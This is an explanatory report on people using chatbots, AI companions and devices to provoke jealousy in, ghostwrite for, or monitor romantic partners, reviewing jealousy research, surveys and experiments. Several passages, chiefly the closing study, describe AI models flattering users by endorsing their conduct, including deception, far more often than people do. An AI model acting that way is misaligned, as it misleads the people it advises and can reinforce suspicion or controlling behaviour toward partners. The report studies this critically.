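# AI companions, assistants and robots used to influence, provoke or monitor romantic partners

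## How AI enters courtship and jealousy, and why people provoke jealousy at all

Some people use chatbots, AI companions and AI-equipped devices in their romantic relationships, often when their partner does not. They ask a chatbot to write to a partner or settle a quarrel, use an artificial lover to make a partner jealous, or monitor a partner or ex with software and devices. The partner or ex may not have agreed to this or know about it. Psychologists did most of the related research on jealousy, on how people hold on to a mate, and on domestic abuse before chatbots could hold a conversation.

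Madeline Salazar, a 29-year-old in New York, used AI to invent a new boyfriend after her ex had moved on. NDTV reported that she took a picture of herself sitting alone on the subway, typed "man resting head on shoulder" into Adobe's image software, and within minutes could pick her favourite from several generated men. Her stated purpose was to make former boyfriends jealous, but she also posted the method on TikTok and Instagram, so the joke may have mattered to her as much as her ex did.

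### Influencing, provoking and monitoring

Salazar's ex is a *third party*, meaning a partner, ex-partner or person being pursued who is affected by what an AI does but isn't its user. Users' actions toward third parties fall roughly into influencing, provoking and monitoring them.

Influencing means using AI to change what a partner thinks, feels or agrees to. The usual tool is an *assistant*, a general-purpose chatbot or agent such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Some people use it for *ghostwriting*, in which an AI writes personal messages that the user sends as their own. For example, a man might paste in his girlfriend's angry text and send back the assistant's apology. Others ask for coaching, such as whether to call her or wait, or for arguments to use in a fight. The responses can suffer from *sycophancy*, a known tendency of these models to agree with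 users and approve of what they did. An assistant might tell someone who admits to having read a boyfriend's diary that anyone would have done the same.

People sometimes discover a partner's conversations with an AI by accident. In Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me*, Lindsey Hall, a 36-year-old in Austin, describes borrowing her sleeping boyfriend's computer to finish a work email and seeing a four-word summary of one of his old conversations in the ChatGPT sidebar.

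Provoking a partner includes *jealousy induction*, which means deliberately making them jealous to get something from them, such as attention or an apology. A typical example is flirting at a party where the partner can see. AI adds a new kind of rival, the *AI companion*, which is a chatbot that a company builds or a user configures to act as a friend or romantic partner. *Artificial intelligence, real emotion* (Hadero, 2024) gives Replika as an example and contrasts such bots with general-purpose chatbots that answer questions and help with homework. The distinction isn't sharp, because users can turn a general-purpose chatbot into a companion. *Woman Turns to Chatbot for AI Relationship* (Sherrer, 2025) describes a married nursing student, known online as Ayrin, who did this with ChatGPT and spent more than 20 hours a week texting it.

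Ayrin's chatbot is a real rival in the sense that it takes time and affection. A staged rival is one that the user sets up for the partner to notice, like Salazar's man on the subway or a companion app left open on the kitchen table. Only staging a rival counts as jealousy induction. A husband may be just as jealous of a chatbot that his wife never meant him to see, but she isn't trying to provoke him.

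Monitoring, or *partner surveillance*, means watching a partner's location, messages, contacts or behaviour, openly or in secret. For example, a couple may agree to share their locations, or a woman may secretly copy her boyfriend's messages into an assistant and ask whether he is lying. *Embodied AI*, meaning AI in a physical device that acts, speaks or senses near people, adds more tools for monitoring, such as robots, smart glasses and home speakers that store audio.

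Monitoring a partner can be part of *coercive control*, a lasting pattern of monitoring, isolating and threatening that takes away the partner's freedom. For example, a husband might check his wife's location every hour, cut her off from her sister and threaten to take the children. *Technology-facilitated abuse* is the use of phones, accounts, devices or software to control, harass or frighten someone, as when an ex who still has the password to the heating turns it off at night. The two overlap, but coercive control doesn't require technology, and a single incident of technology-facilitated abuse is not yet a lasting pattern.

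Some uses fit none of these headings well. Digital Today, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that people had adapted Colleague.skill, a workplace tool meant to preserve a colleague's knowledge and writing style, to build chatbots that imitate their exes. One user uploaded thousands of chat logs, went through a second breakup with the imitation, and said it helped them see the relationship more rationally. Such a chatbot doesn't contact or monitor the ex, but it is built from the ex's private messages, and the report raises the question of consent.

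A *dual-use request* is one that an abuser and a victim might make in the same words. A wife might ask "How do I see where my husband's phone is?" to control him, or to make sure he is far away before she leaves with the children. *Non-refusal* means that a model produced the harmful content in a test, with or without a warning. If a tester asks for a message that will scare an ex into replying, and the model writes it but adds a line about respecting boundaries, that counts as non-refusal.

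### Jealousy needs three parties

In everyday speech, people use "jealous" for two different feelings. Envy involves two people, one of whom wants what the other has. Jealousy involves a third, because it is the fear of losing an existing bond to a rival. A single man who wishes he had his friend's marriage is envious. If the friend sees his wife laughing with the single man and fears losing her to him, the friend is jealous.

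Ellis and Weinstein (1986), in *Jealousy and the Social Psychology of Emotional Experience*, described jealousy as involving an attachment between two people, valued resources that flow through that attachment, and a third person whom one partner sees as intruding on it by giving or receiving those resources. The jealous partner fears losing control over the resources. This mostly fits AI, because people can give time, attention and sexual interest to a chatbot, and in Ellis and Weinstein's account the threat lies in where these go. But they wrote of a third *person*, and whether people react to software as they would to a person is a question for experiments.

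Huelsnitz et al. (2018) cite a definition of jealousy by the psychologists White and Mullen in which the rival is "perhaps imaginary", so jealousy does not require that anything has happened, or even that the rival exists. This is why it can be provoked, and why Salazar's picture only had to be believed.

### Why people make a partner jealous on purpose

Provoking jealousy puts at risk a relationship that the provoker usually wants to keep. In 1980, the psychologist Gregory White proposed that people do it to gain power. In many couples, one partner is more involved and has more to lose from a breakup, which gives them less leverage in disputes. Making the other person jealous can restore some of that leverage by reminding them that they could lose something too. Later work by Fleischmann, Spitzberg, Andersen and Roesch (2005) helped establish how psychologists now define jealousy induction,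 as behaviour designed to make a partner perceive a threat from a rival.

For a long time researchers had no tested way to measure attempts to make a partner jealous. *Development of the Romantic Jealousy-Induction Scale* (Mattingly, Whitson and Mattingly, 2012) introduced two questionnaires, one on how much people do this and one on why. Answers to the second fell into five motives. People who scored high on these measures tended to be more jealous themselves, less satisfied and committed, and more aware of alternatives to their partner. They were also more anxious and avoidant about attachment, and reported more game-playing and more obsessive love.

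This is slightly at odds with White, who describes the provoker as the more involved partner, while Mattingly's provokers report low commitment. Both can be true, since the more involved partner in a weakly committed couple may still have low commitment. But it seems more likely that provokers are a mixed group, including people trying to hold on to the relationship and people close to leaving it.

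Tortoriello, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *Do narcissists try to make romantic partners jealous on purpose?*, gave both questionnaires to 237 American undergraduates, 166 of them women, with an average age just under 19. The table gives the five motives with a sample ending for the sentence "I do so because…", the students' average agreement, and the correlation between each motive and how much a student tried to induce jealousy. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 a perfect one.)

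| Motive | Sample item | Average agreement | Correlation with inducing jealousy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | "I want assurance that my relationship is strong" | 3.97 | 0.28 |
| Testing or strengthening the relationship | "I want to test my partner's love for me" | 3.59 | 0.35 |
| Making up for low self-esteem | "I feel inadequate" | 3.33 | 0.36 |
| Revenge | "I want to get revenge because my partner had made me jealous" | 2.72 | 0.51 |
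| Power and control | "I want to gain power over my partner" | 2.40 | 0.57 |

Students agreed most with motives related to insecurity and least with power, yet power and revenge were most strongly associated with provoking jealousy. People who do it occasionally may want reassurance, while those who do it habitually may want the upper hand. Another possible explanation is that the averages include students who seldom or never provoke jealousy and were partly guessing at their own motives. Either way, neither a person nor a chatbot asked to help could tell the motive from a single act.

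Narcissism, the study's main subject, was only modestly related to inducing jealousy. Grandiose narcissists, who are confident and dominant, induced slightly more jealousy than others (a correlation of 0.15), and of the five motives, only power rose with their narcissism scores. Vulnerable narcissists, who are fearful and have low self-esteem, also induced more jealousy (a correlation of 0.16 or 0.22, depending on the questionnaire), and the other motives generally rose with their scores as well. Tortoriello and colleagues warn that these findings rely on self-report and cannot establish cause.

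There is some reason to doubt that provoking jealousy works. ScienceBlog reported three experiments in which people who saw, imagined or remembered others showing interest in their partner then felt less desire for the partner and put less into the relationship. Harry Reis, a psychologist at the University of Rochester, attributed this to worry about "mate poaching", which people protect themselves against by pulling back. So a man who invents an admirer to make his girlfriend hold on tighter may make her pull back instead, and if she detects the trick, she has another reason to leave. The experiments did not test deliberate provocation, though.

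### Watching and provoking on one list

In a separate line of research, the evolutionary psychologist David Buss in 1988 listed 104 things people do to keep a mate. He grouped them into 19 tactics, including jealousy induction, that range "from vigilance to violence". Vigilance includes snooping through a partner's belongings and calling to check that she is where she said she would be. Jealousy induction includes talking to another woman at a party to make one's partner jealous. The list also includes buying expensive gifts and holding hands in front of other men.

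Buss's first samples were college students. In *From Vigilance to Violence*, Buss and Shackelford (1997) then studied 107 couples married for less than a year, found through marriage licence records in a Midwestern county. Each spouse rated how often they had performed each act in the past year, from never (0) to often (3). Men put more effort into keeping wives who were young or whom they found attractive, and women put more effort into keeping husbands who had high incomes or strove for status. Men also did more when they thought their wives were likely to be unfaithful.

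Buss and Shackelford explain these patterns by natural selection. They answer the charge that evolutionary psychologists tell "just-so stories" by pointing out that they compare rival evolutionary hypotheses. The results can be used without settling that dispute. The finding about suspicion matters most for the third party, because a husband's efforts were associated with what he believed about his wife, whether or not he was right.

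Some of the tactics make staying more pleasant, and others make leaving harder. In the second group, Shackelford and Buss (2000) include going out with other men to make a husband jealous, monopolising a partner's time, punishing infidelity and threatening self-harm.

The figures on violence come from several studies. Buss, Shackelford and McKibbin (2008), in *The Mate Retention Inventory-Short Form (MRI-SF)*, cut the list to 38 items and tried it on 467 men, who described their own behaviour, and 565 women, who described their partner's. A further 625 people answered questions about sexual coercion. All were in heterosexual relationships, and most were in their twenties. These are the correlations for the two tactics that concern monitoring and provoking:

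| | Vigilance, men on themselves | Vigilance, women on their partner | Jealousy induction, men on themselves | Jealousy induction, women on their partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Violence | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.22 |
| Injury | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Sexual coercion (second sample) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

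Checking up on a partner (vigilance) is more consistently associated with violence than provoking jealousy is. Vigilance also correlates with controlling behaviour, but some correlation is expected because checking up on a partner is more or less a form of control, so the two questionnaires overlap. Violence is a cleaner test, and even the largest correlation with it, 0.32, means that vigilance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between men. Most men who check up on a girlfriend do not hit her. Affection and gifts had almost no relation to violence (0.03 each in the women's reports), so violent men do not simply do more of every behaviour.

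Another problem is that the same person reported both measures in each correlation. A woman who is angry with her partner may remember more snooping and more shoving. The last of three studies in *When we hurt the ones we love* (Euler, Buss and colleagues, 2005) addressed this by asking the husbands in 107 couples about their mate retention and the wives about their husbands' violence. Particular tactics still predicted violence. According to Buss and colleagues, the tactics associated with violence in that work included vigilance, monopolising a partner's time, emotional manipulation and running down rivals.

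These studies of men's violence do not cover women who provoke jealousy. Kaufman-Parks, Longmore and colleagues (2019), in *Inducing Jealousy and Intimate Partner Violence Among Young Adults*, analysed data on 892 young adults and found that jealousy induction was associated with partner violence even after they controlled for other factors. This could be because provocation sets off a violent partner, because violent people also like to provoke, or because a bad relationship produces both.

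Jealousy can also be a pretext. *The role of jealousy and infidelity in intimate partner violence against women*, a 2025 synthesis of five qualitative studies, distinguishes jealousy that comes before violence from jealousy that a man uses as a means, for example to coerce sex, and from accusations of infidelity that are themselves psychological violence. In an earlier review, the same researchers often could not tell whether an accuser was jealous or wanted to reassert control. This is also hard to tell when a user writes "I think she's cheating on me" to a chatbot, which has much less information than the researchers had.

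### What AI might change

None of this research involved AI. Combined with what chatbots can do, it suggests some predictions that still need to be tested.

Provoking jealousy used to require another person, who might refuse to play along, get hurt, or tell the partner the truth. An artificial rival costs little. The Spectator's *Could you fall in love with a chatbot?* gives $30 a month as the price of Ani, the flirtatious anime character that comes with Elon Musk's Grok. If effort and embarrassment held people back, more of them should now try it. But a rival that anyone can buy may also be a poor threat, because it doesn't show that anyone else wants the provoker. An invented human boyfriend avoids this problem as long as the ex believes he is real.

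Several of the 19 tactics, from cold stares to beatings, are aimed at the rival, and a jealous person cannot use them on a chatbot. That person might instead put more effort into tactics aimed at the partner, such as reading her chat logs or demanding all her free time. Both of these are among the tactics associated with violence. This shift is speculative, and it assumes that people can be jealous of a machine.

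AI's ability to write fluent text on demand should matter most for tactics that consist of words, such as emotional manipulation, which includes pleading that one cannot live without the partner. In the women's reports to Buss and colleagues, emotional manipulation had the highest correlation with injury of all the tactics, though at 0.23 it was still weak. With AI, a person who is bad with words, or who would have given up after the third unanswered message, can send a thirtieth that reads as well as the first. AI can also help someone who wants to apologise properly, and nothing in the psychological research indicates which use would be more common.

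A friend giving relationship advice may know both partners, may have seen the fight, and gets tired of the subject, but an AI assistant has only the user's account and whatever messages the user chose to paste in. If the assistant tends to agree with the user, it will probably strengthen their suspicions. Among the couples Buss and Shackelford studied, suspicion was associated with men's efforts to hold on to their wives. But if someone types an accusation to a chatbot instead of sending it to their partner, a good answer might talk them out of it.

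### What each kind of evidence can show

Questionnaire studies like those above show which behaviours go together, but seldom why. Mancini (2026), in *Measuring jealousy in intimate relationships*, judges most jealousy scales adequately reliable and valid but finds them weak at identifying what makes jealousy pathological. Surveys of AI use indicate how many people admit to a behaviour, but they normally cover only the user, not the third party. Experiments can establish cause, but only over minutes or days and within ethical limits. Huelsnitz et al., for example, built a task in which a threat to the relationship grows step by step, and designed it to avoid harming participants' real relationships.

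Couples' accounts describe the order of events and the motives, but usually from one side and in striking cases picked by a journalist. Court records are better checked, but they include only conduct that someone reported and a prosecutor or plaintiff pursued, so they cannot show how common it is. Examining a product shows what it can do to a partner, and testing a chatbot shows how one model answered one set of prompts, but neither shows how often people try. Company rules and laws show what someone has promised or forbidden, and enforcement has to be checked separately.

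## Surveys of AI use in dating and relationships

Pollsters have asked Americans whether they flirt with chatbots, whether they have an AI girlfriend or boyfriend, and whether an assistant drafts their dating messages. None of the surveys below has a published question about using AI to make a partner jealous or check up on them, so the prevalence of both is unknown. The surveys do measure how many people use AI for romance or advice, how many hide it, and how many call it cheating.

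### AI companions among people with partners

*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on people who already have a partner. It surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, using panels from the survey company Qualtrics. Respondents answered, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (often), whether they had ever chatted with an AI companion "that acts like a committed romantic partner". Fifteen percent answered "often", and another 34% had done so less often. Nearly 18% of men answered "often", about five percentage points more than women, as did 17% of married people and 13% of those who were dating.

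The paper interprets "often" as at least once a month, based on other surveys, but respondents chose a word and not a number. The definition of a romantic companion was broad enough to cover systems that simulate "romantic, sexual, or emotional relationships", and ChatGPT was the most used platform. Someone who tells ChatGPT about their day every evening might have counted that as using a romantic companion.

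Among the frequent users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about their use, 11% said their partner was somewhat aware, and 14% said mostly aware. The 55% whose partner was not fully aware make up about 8% of everyone surveyed, and the 30% whose partner knew nothing make up between 4% and 5%. Willoughby and colleagues questioned only one person in each couple, so these figures reflect what users believe their partners know.

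Half of the frequent users expected their partner to react well to finding out, yet 69% of those hiding their use said it was important that their partner not learn its full extent. The paper presents these findings as contradictory, but the first figure includes people whose partners already know and don't mind. Among those who had not fully told their partner, 52% expected disapproval.

Some numbers differ within the report. The share of users who wish their partner behaved more like their AI companion is 50% in the summary and 60% in the main text.

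### Why the link with instability does not show cause

Willoughby and colleagues then compared people who often both chatted and role-played with an AI companion (9%) to everyone else. They used regressions to estimate how outcomes differed between the two groups after adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance. The table gives the predicted chance of a high score on each measure.

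| High score on | Frequent users | Everyone else | Difference in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 56.9% | 49.3% | 36% higher |
| Stability | 28.2% | 42.4% | 46% lower |
| Communication | 73.9% | 82.4% | 40% lower |

For stability and communication, the report describes the drop in odds in the last column as a drop in likelihood, which overstates the difference. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The chance of good communication was 74% for frequent users and 82% for the others, so the chance was about a tenth lower, while the odds were about 40% lower. The report's chart also labels the comparison group "No AI Use", although it includes people who use companions occasionally.

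The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether AI use or relationship instability came first. Its data cannot distinguish a man who started talking to an AI girlfriend when he already expected his marriage to end from a man whose marriage is ending because of his AI girlfriend. AI use and instability could also have a common cause. Frequent users reported more pornography use and more sex with their partners, and their higher satisfaction was limited to physical intimacy. This suggests that they may be more interested in sex, which the regressions did not adjust for. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to question the same couples repeatedly, starting before either partner used an AI companion.

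*Simulated Soulmates*, published jointly by the Institute for Family Studies and Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, acknowledges that the direction of causation is unclear. But a heading in its summary states that secret soulmates "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", and the report suggests that the AI may be quietly undermining users' desire to stay with their partner. Both institutes exist partly to strengthen marriage and family life, which is a reason to trust the tables more than the headings, though not to reject the data.

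### How many people use AI for romance

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center in North Carolina, used a much looser definition of "AI companion users". It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves. YouGov interviewed 4,268 American internet users for the report on 18–22 May 2026, and 27% of adult internet users met the definition. Only 9% of these companion users had used AI for romantic chat, or about 2.4% of adult internet users.

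This is hard to reconcile with *Secret Soulmates*, which reports that 15% of partnered young people do something similar "often" and nearly half have done it at some point. People under 30 make up roughly a fifth of American adults, so even if everyone in the Elon survey who had used AI for romantic chat were under 30, only about 12% of that age group would have done it in the past six months. Different wording could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

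The Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel at random instead of letting people sign up, also got low figures. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 4% of adults (8% of chatbot users) use chatbots for companionship. The survey included no question about romance. Among chatbot users, 13% said chatbots help their relationships with other people, 15% said chatbots hurt them, and 72% said neither.

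Higher figures usually come from surveys with looser questions. iHeart's *Only Half Of Adults Consider An AI Romance Cheating* (2025) reports a survey of 1,012 American adults by Vantage Point Counseling, a practice in Dallas. In the survey, 28.6% reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with AI, but casual sexual chats counted. Vantage Point Counseling's *Artificial Romance* divides these people into four groups. Up to 53% were in a committed relationship with a human, and up to 34% were cheating or dating casually. The practice appears to have added these two figures to conclude that as many as 87% had some human relationship. But the four groups add up to 144%, so some people must be in more than one, which makes the sum of any two unreliable.

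Answers to hypothetical questions vary even more. The security company Norton surveyed 14,003 adults in 14 countries for *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), and according to Tom's Guide's *Study*, 77% of online daters would consider dating an AI. But in Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults, 92% said they were unlikely to consider it. The gap may partly arise because Norton's figure covers only online daters and "would consider" is easy to agree to, but it is too large for either figure to be of much use alone.

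Perhaps a few percent of American adults, and one in ten young adults, use AI for romance. Willoughby and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

### Dating messages and relationship advice

The main source on singles is *Singles in America*, an annual survey by the dating company Match (2025) and researchers at the Kinsey Institute. Global Dating Insights' *Use of AI in Online Dating Surges 300%* reports from the 14th edition, published in June 2025, that 26% of singles used AI in dating, including nearly half of Gen Z. This was up 333% in a year, from the 6% reported in Global Dating Insights' *Match Releases 13th Annual ‘Singles in America’ Study*. The 26% includes people who use AI to polish their own profiles, write messages or screen matches, so the share who have AI ghostwrite their messages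 must be lower.

Match Group, Match's parent company, surveyed about 1,000 singles aged 18 to 39 in spring 2026. According to its *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits*, 64% "can see" AI helping with dating, including 27% who picked help with keeping a conversation going. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reported that roughly 64% say AI helps them with such tasks, but respondents were giving an opinion about what AI might do rather than reporting their own use.

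For personal advice, 60% of these singles turn to friends and 20% to AI. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an independent April poll of 1,082 American citizens, had a similar result. In that poll, 25% had used AI for advice on a personal matter, not necessarily a relationship, and half were unwilling to consider it. Among Elon's companion users, 29% (about 8% of adult internet users) had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships. One respondent described telling ChatGPT about arguments with a boyfriend over how often to have sex, and said it validates their feelings. Of all the companion users, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much.

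A few companies have asked about uses closer to influencing or monitoring a third party:

- The matchmaking firm Arrows polled 1,008 singles in February 2026. Global Dating Insights' *Arrows Survey* reports that 54% had used AI for some part of dating, and that 52% of women and 39% of men used it to analyse chats and get advice. These last two figures are probably shares of those who used AI at all. Analysing a chat means giving an assistant the other person's messages, but most people who do this are probably trying to work out whether someone likes them, not whether someone is cheating.
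- According to CMOtech US's *AI in love lives* (2026), the company Use Postal found that 9% of 1,000 adults in relationships had used AI to avoid an argument with their partner. Another 16% said they had broken up with someone, or would do so, because that person used AI-generated advice in the relationship. That question combines something people did with something they imagine doing, so it cannot show how many couples have split up over AI.
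- The security company Malwarebytes (2026) surveyed 1,500 adults in the US, Britain and the German-speaking countries, and found that one in three daily AI users think it is fine to make explicit images of people they know. This is an opinion, and the people in question need not be partners or exes.

### What people count as cheating

Four surveys asked whether romance with an AI is cheating. Talker Research published its own results, as did Willoughby and colleagues. Match's figure comes from a summary by the radio station Alice 96.5, *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?*, and Vantage Point's comes from the radio presenter Scotty (2025).

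| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Called it cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talker Research, July 2026 | 2,000 US adults | Flirting with AI | 24% |
| Willoughby and colleagues, 2026 | 2,431 partnered adults aged 18–30 | Using an AI companion | About 32% |
| Match, 2025 (via Alice 96.5) | US singles | Having an AI girlfriend or boyfriend | 40% |
| Vantage Point, 2025 (via Scotty) | 1,012 US adults | An AI romance | 49% |

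The share of respondents who call the behaviour cheating rises as the behaviour sounds more serious, although the four samples also differ. No sample had a clear majority who called it cheating.

Many couples may disagree about whether using an AI companion is cheating. In *Secret Soulmates*, 40% said it is not and 28% were neutral. If people paired up regardless of their views on this, in about a quarter of couples one partner would say it is cheating and the other would say it is not. The real share is probably lower, because partners tend to be alike, but many people who see nothing wrong with their AI companion presumably have a partner who does.

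Young adults are both the most likely to flirt with AI and the most likely to object to it. *Men Are Flirting With AI Chatbots More Than You Think, Survey Reveals* (Fike, 2026) reports that 27% of Gen Z respondents to the Talker poll said they had had romantic or sexual chats with AI, and 36% called it a "dealbreaker". Talker's summary describes the 36% as people who consider it cheating, which is not quite the same, since some people forgive cheating. Fike wonders whether this is hypocrisy, but the people who flirt and the people who object may be different people, and some of those who flirt are single.

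In Match Group's survey, two in five singles said they would refuse to date someone who uses an AI companion app, as did 51% of women aged 18 to 24. Match Group sells dating apps, so it benefits if people believe that AI is no substitute for a human partner. People's stated objections may also differ from what makes them jealous, which experiments could test.

### Opt-in panels and shame

Most of these surveys use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward. Pollsters can adjust a panel to match the country on age, sex and education, but adjusting for time spent online is much harder. People who fill in surveys on their phones probably also talk to chatbots more than average.

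Some panel members also click through without reading, which matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 5% of people really use an AI companion often, and that one respondent in ten picks at random from four answers. Then 7% of respondents would answer "often", and more than a third of them would be random clickers. The survey's findings about frequent users, such as how many hide their use from their partner, would partly describe people who have no AI companion.

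Willoughby and colleagues took precautions against careless answers, including attention checks and removing people who gave the same answer throughout. Even so, 15% of their final sample described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, which is unusually high for young Americans. This suggests that either some careless answers remained or the panel was not typical.

Shame, by contrast, can make reported use too low, because people may not admit to having an AI girlfriend even in an anonymous survey. Those who hide it from their partner are probably also the most likely to hide it from a pollster, so the secrecy figures may be too low. In the Talker poll, 2% of baby boomers reported romantic or sexual chats with AI, but reluctance to admit to them may explain some of the gap with Gen Z.

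A survey question about using AI to provoke or monitor a partner would be especially prone to underreporting. People have good reason to deny secretly reading a girlfriend's messages, and a man who pastes them into ChatGPT to ask if she sounds guilty may think of it as getting advice. Pollsters could instead ask people whether a partner has done this to them, as surveys of domestic abuse do. But people can only report what they have noticed, and a woman may have no way to tell that her boyfriend used a chatbot to write his apology or showed it her messages.

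## Experiments on AI-written messages and one-sided advice

Unlike pollsters, experimenters can choose whether a person or an AI writes a message and what to tell readers about its origin. Researchers have also randomly assigned people to flattering or critical chatbots, then asked whether they would apologise after a conflict.

### Ghostwriting in practice

*Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes a box that the artist Olivia Tai set up in a San Francisco park for passers-by to confess their AI secrets. One person wrote, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." Others admitted to using AI to write a breakup text and to win an argument.

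Daters most often use chatbots to draft messages to matches and interpret the replies, the same agency reported in *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (ABC News, 2026). The people it interviewed disagreed about receiving such messages. Mason Naung, a 25-year-old student, could accept AI for an opening line but would see it as a "small red flag" after that. Clara Sullivan, 22, said she would not reply. Dani Cohen, 27, would rather get an AI-written farewell than none.

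### What recipients think when they know

In an early experiment on AI-written messages, Liu, Kang and Wei (2023) had 208 participants imagine keeping up a friendship with a fictional person called Taylor, according to Ohio State University's student newspaper, The Lantern. When participants learned that Taylor had used AI to help write a message, they found the message less appropriate and felt less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of it. According to The Decoder's *Don't use ChatGPT to message friends if you want healthy relationships*, these reactions depended on how much effort participants thought Taylor had made, not on the quality of the message.

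Help from another person did just as much damage as help from AI, so the participants may have objected to Taylor getting any help, rather than to the use of AI in particular.

Later work found a similar penalty in a much larger sample. For *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*, Scott Claessens and colleagues ran six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code to love letters, apology notes and wedding vows. According to a University of Kent summary, the penalty was largest for personal tasks. Participants saw people who used AI for personal messages as lazier, less caring, less authentic and less trustworthy, even when those people had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it.

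Effort may be only part of the explanation. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants read a message of apology, thanks or blame, sometimes with a note that AI had helped write parts of it. They treated the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. An AI-assisted apology would therefore count for less, because the recipient can't tell how much of the regret is the sender's own. By the same logic, an AI-assisted accusation should reflect less badly on the sender.

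### Most recipients do not suspect AI

In all of these experiments, the researchers told readers about the AI. A partner who gets a ghostwritten text usually has only the text.

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants read a message that ChatGPT had written and judged its supposed sender, Alex. Some were told that Alex wrote it, some that AI did, and some that it could be either, while a fourth group was told nothing about its origin. In an article for the University of Michigan, one of the researchers describes two such experiments with more than 1,300 Americans. Participants thought less of the sender when they knew that AI had written the message. But most people who were told nothing did not consider that AI might have written it, including people who write with AI themselves.

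Even when asked directly, participants in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) could barely tell AI-altered posts from the originals, and when in doubt they assumed a human had written them. They trusted the two kinds of post about equally. The same paper describes a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which Airbnb hosts seemed less trustworthy when their profiles were labelled as written with an AI assistant, even though humans had written them.

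LinkedIn posts and Airbnb profiles are written for strangers, and someone who has read a partner's texts for five years may notice a change in style that a stranger would miss. But the strangers in these experiments are a fair comparison for early dating. The results suggest that ghostwriting does the sender little harm until the recipient finds out, which gives the sender a reason to hide it.

People who send AI-written messages as their own seem to feel that this is deceptive. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* describes five experiments in which people imagined doing this with love letters, birthday cards and similar messages. They expected to feel guiltier than if they had written the messages themselves. Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behaviour at Kennesaw State University, told the ABC News reporter that the guilt comes from dishonesty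 and was no weaker among people with previous experience of AI. Guilt does not seem to stop people, though, judging by what was in Tai's box.

### Whether AI help changes attraction or trust

There is less evidence on whether AI ghostwriting makes anyone more attractive. In *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating*, Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) write that evidence is scarcest on how people react to receiving machine-generated profiles and messages. They released survey data from the dating platform Fledge.Love, but a survey of attitudes cannot show whether an AI-written message leads to a better date.

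In an experiment reported in *Flirting With or Through Media*, heterosexual men rated sexualised messages from either Anna, a woman writing through a computer, or Ada, a voice assistant. They rated Anna's flirtatiousness at 3.38 on a five-point scale and Ada's at 2.44, and found Anna's messages more interesting. This is indirect evidence about ghostwritten messages. If appeal depends on who seems to be flirting, a ghostwritten message should keep its appeal because it seems to come from a person.

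The most favourable result on trust comes from a game played for money. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, each of 94 people wrote a message to persuade other players to trust them, half of them with a tool that suggested the next words as they typed. In the first of two studies, 602 recipients then decided how far to trust the writers, and each point they earned was worth ten cents. The researchers concluded that AI help let people build trust more efficiently. But the tool only completed sentences that people had begun, and recipients risked only small sums.

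A dater's message also sets expectations about what the sender is like in person. In ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026), Logan Ury, who directs relationship science at the dating app Hinge, says daters should use AI as a "wingman" and not a ghostwriter, so that the person who turns up to the date is the one the match has been talking to. Hinge sells AI-powered conversation starters, so Ury has an interest in which uses of AI are considered acceptable. Tai and Claessens accept more help in some cases, such as for couples without a common native language or people with dyslexia. In those cases the recipient may gain too, since they might otherwise get a message they can't understand.

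### How often chatbots take the user's side

People also ask chatbots who was right in a fight. The main study of how this affects them is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Between March and August 2025, the researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, three Llama models from Meta, two models from Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5.

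The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because it matches the average of the figures for the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). If so, the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time on general advice questions, compared with 39% for people. That rate excludes responses that took no clear side, and the typical model took a clear side on only 885 of 3,027 questions. The models still endorsed actions much more often than people did when the researchers counted the other responses in different ways.

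The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. The human figure is 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. The third set contained statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

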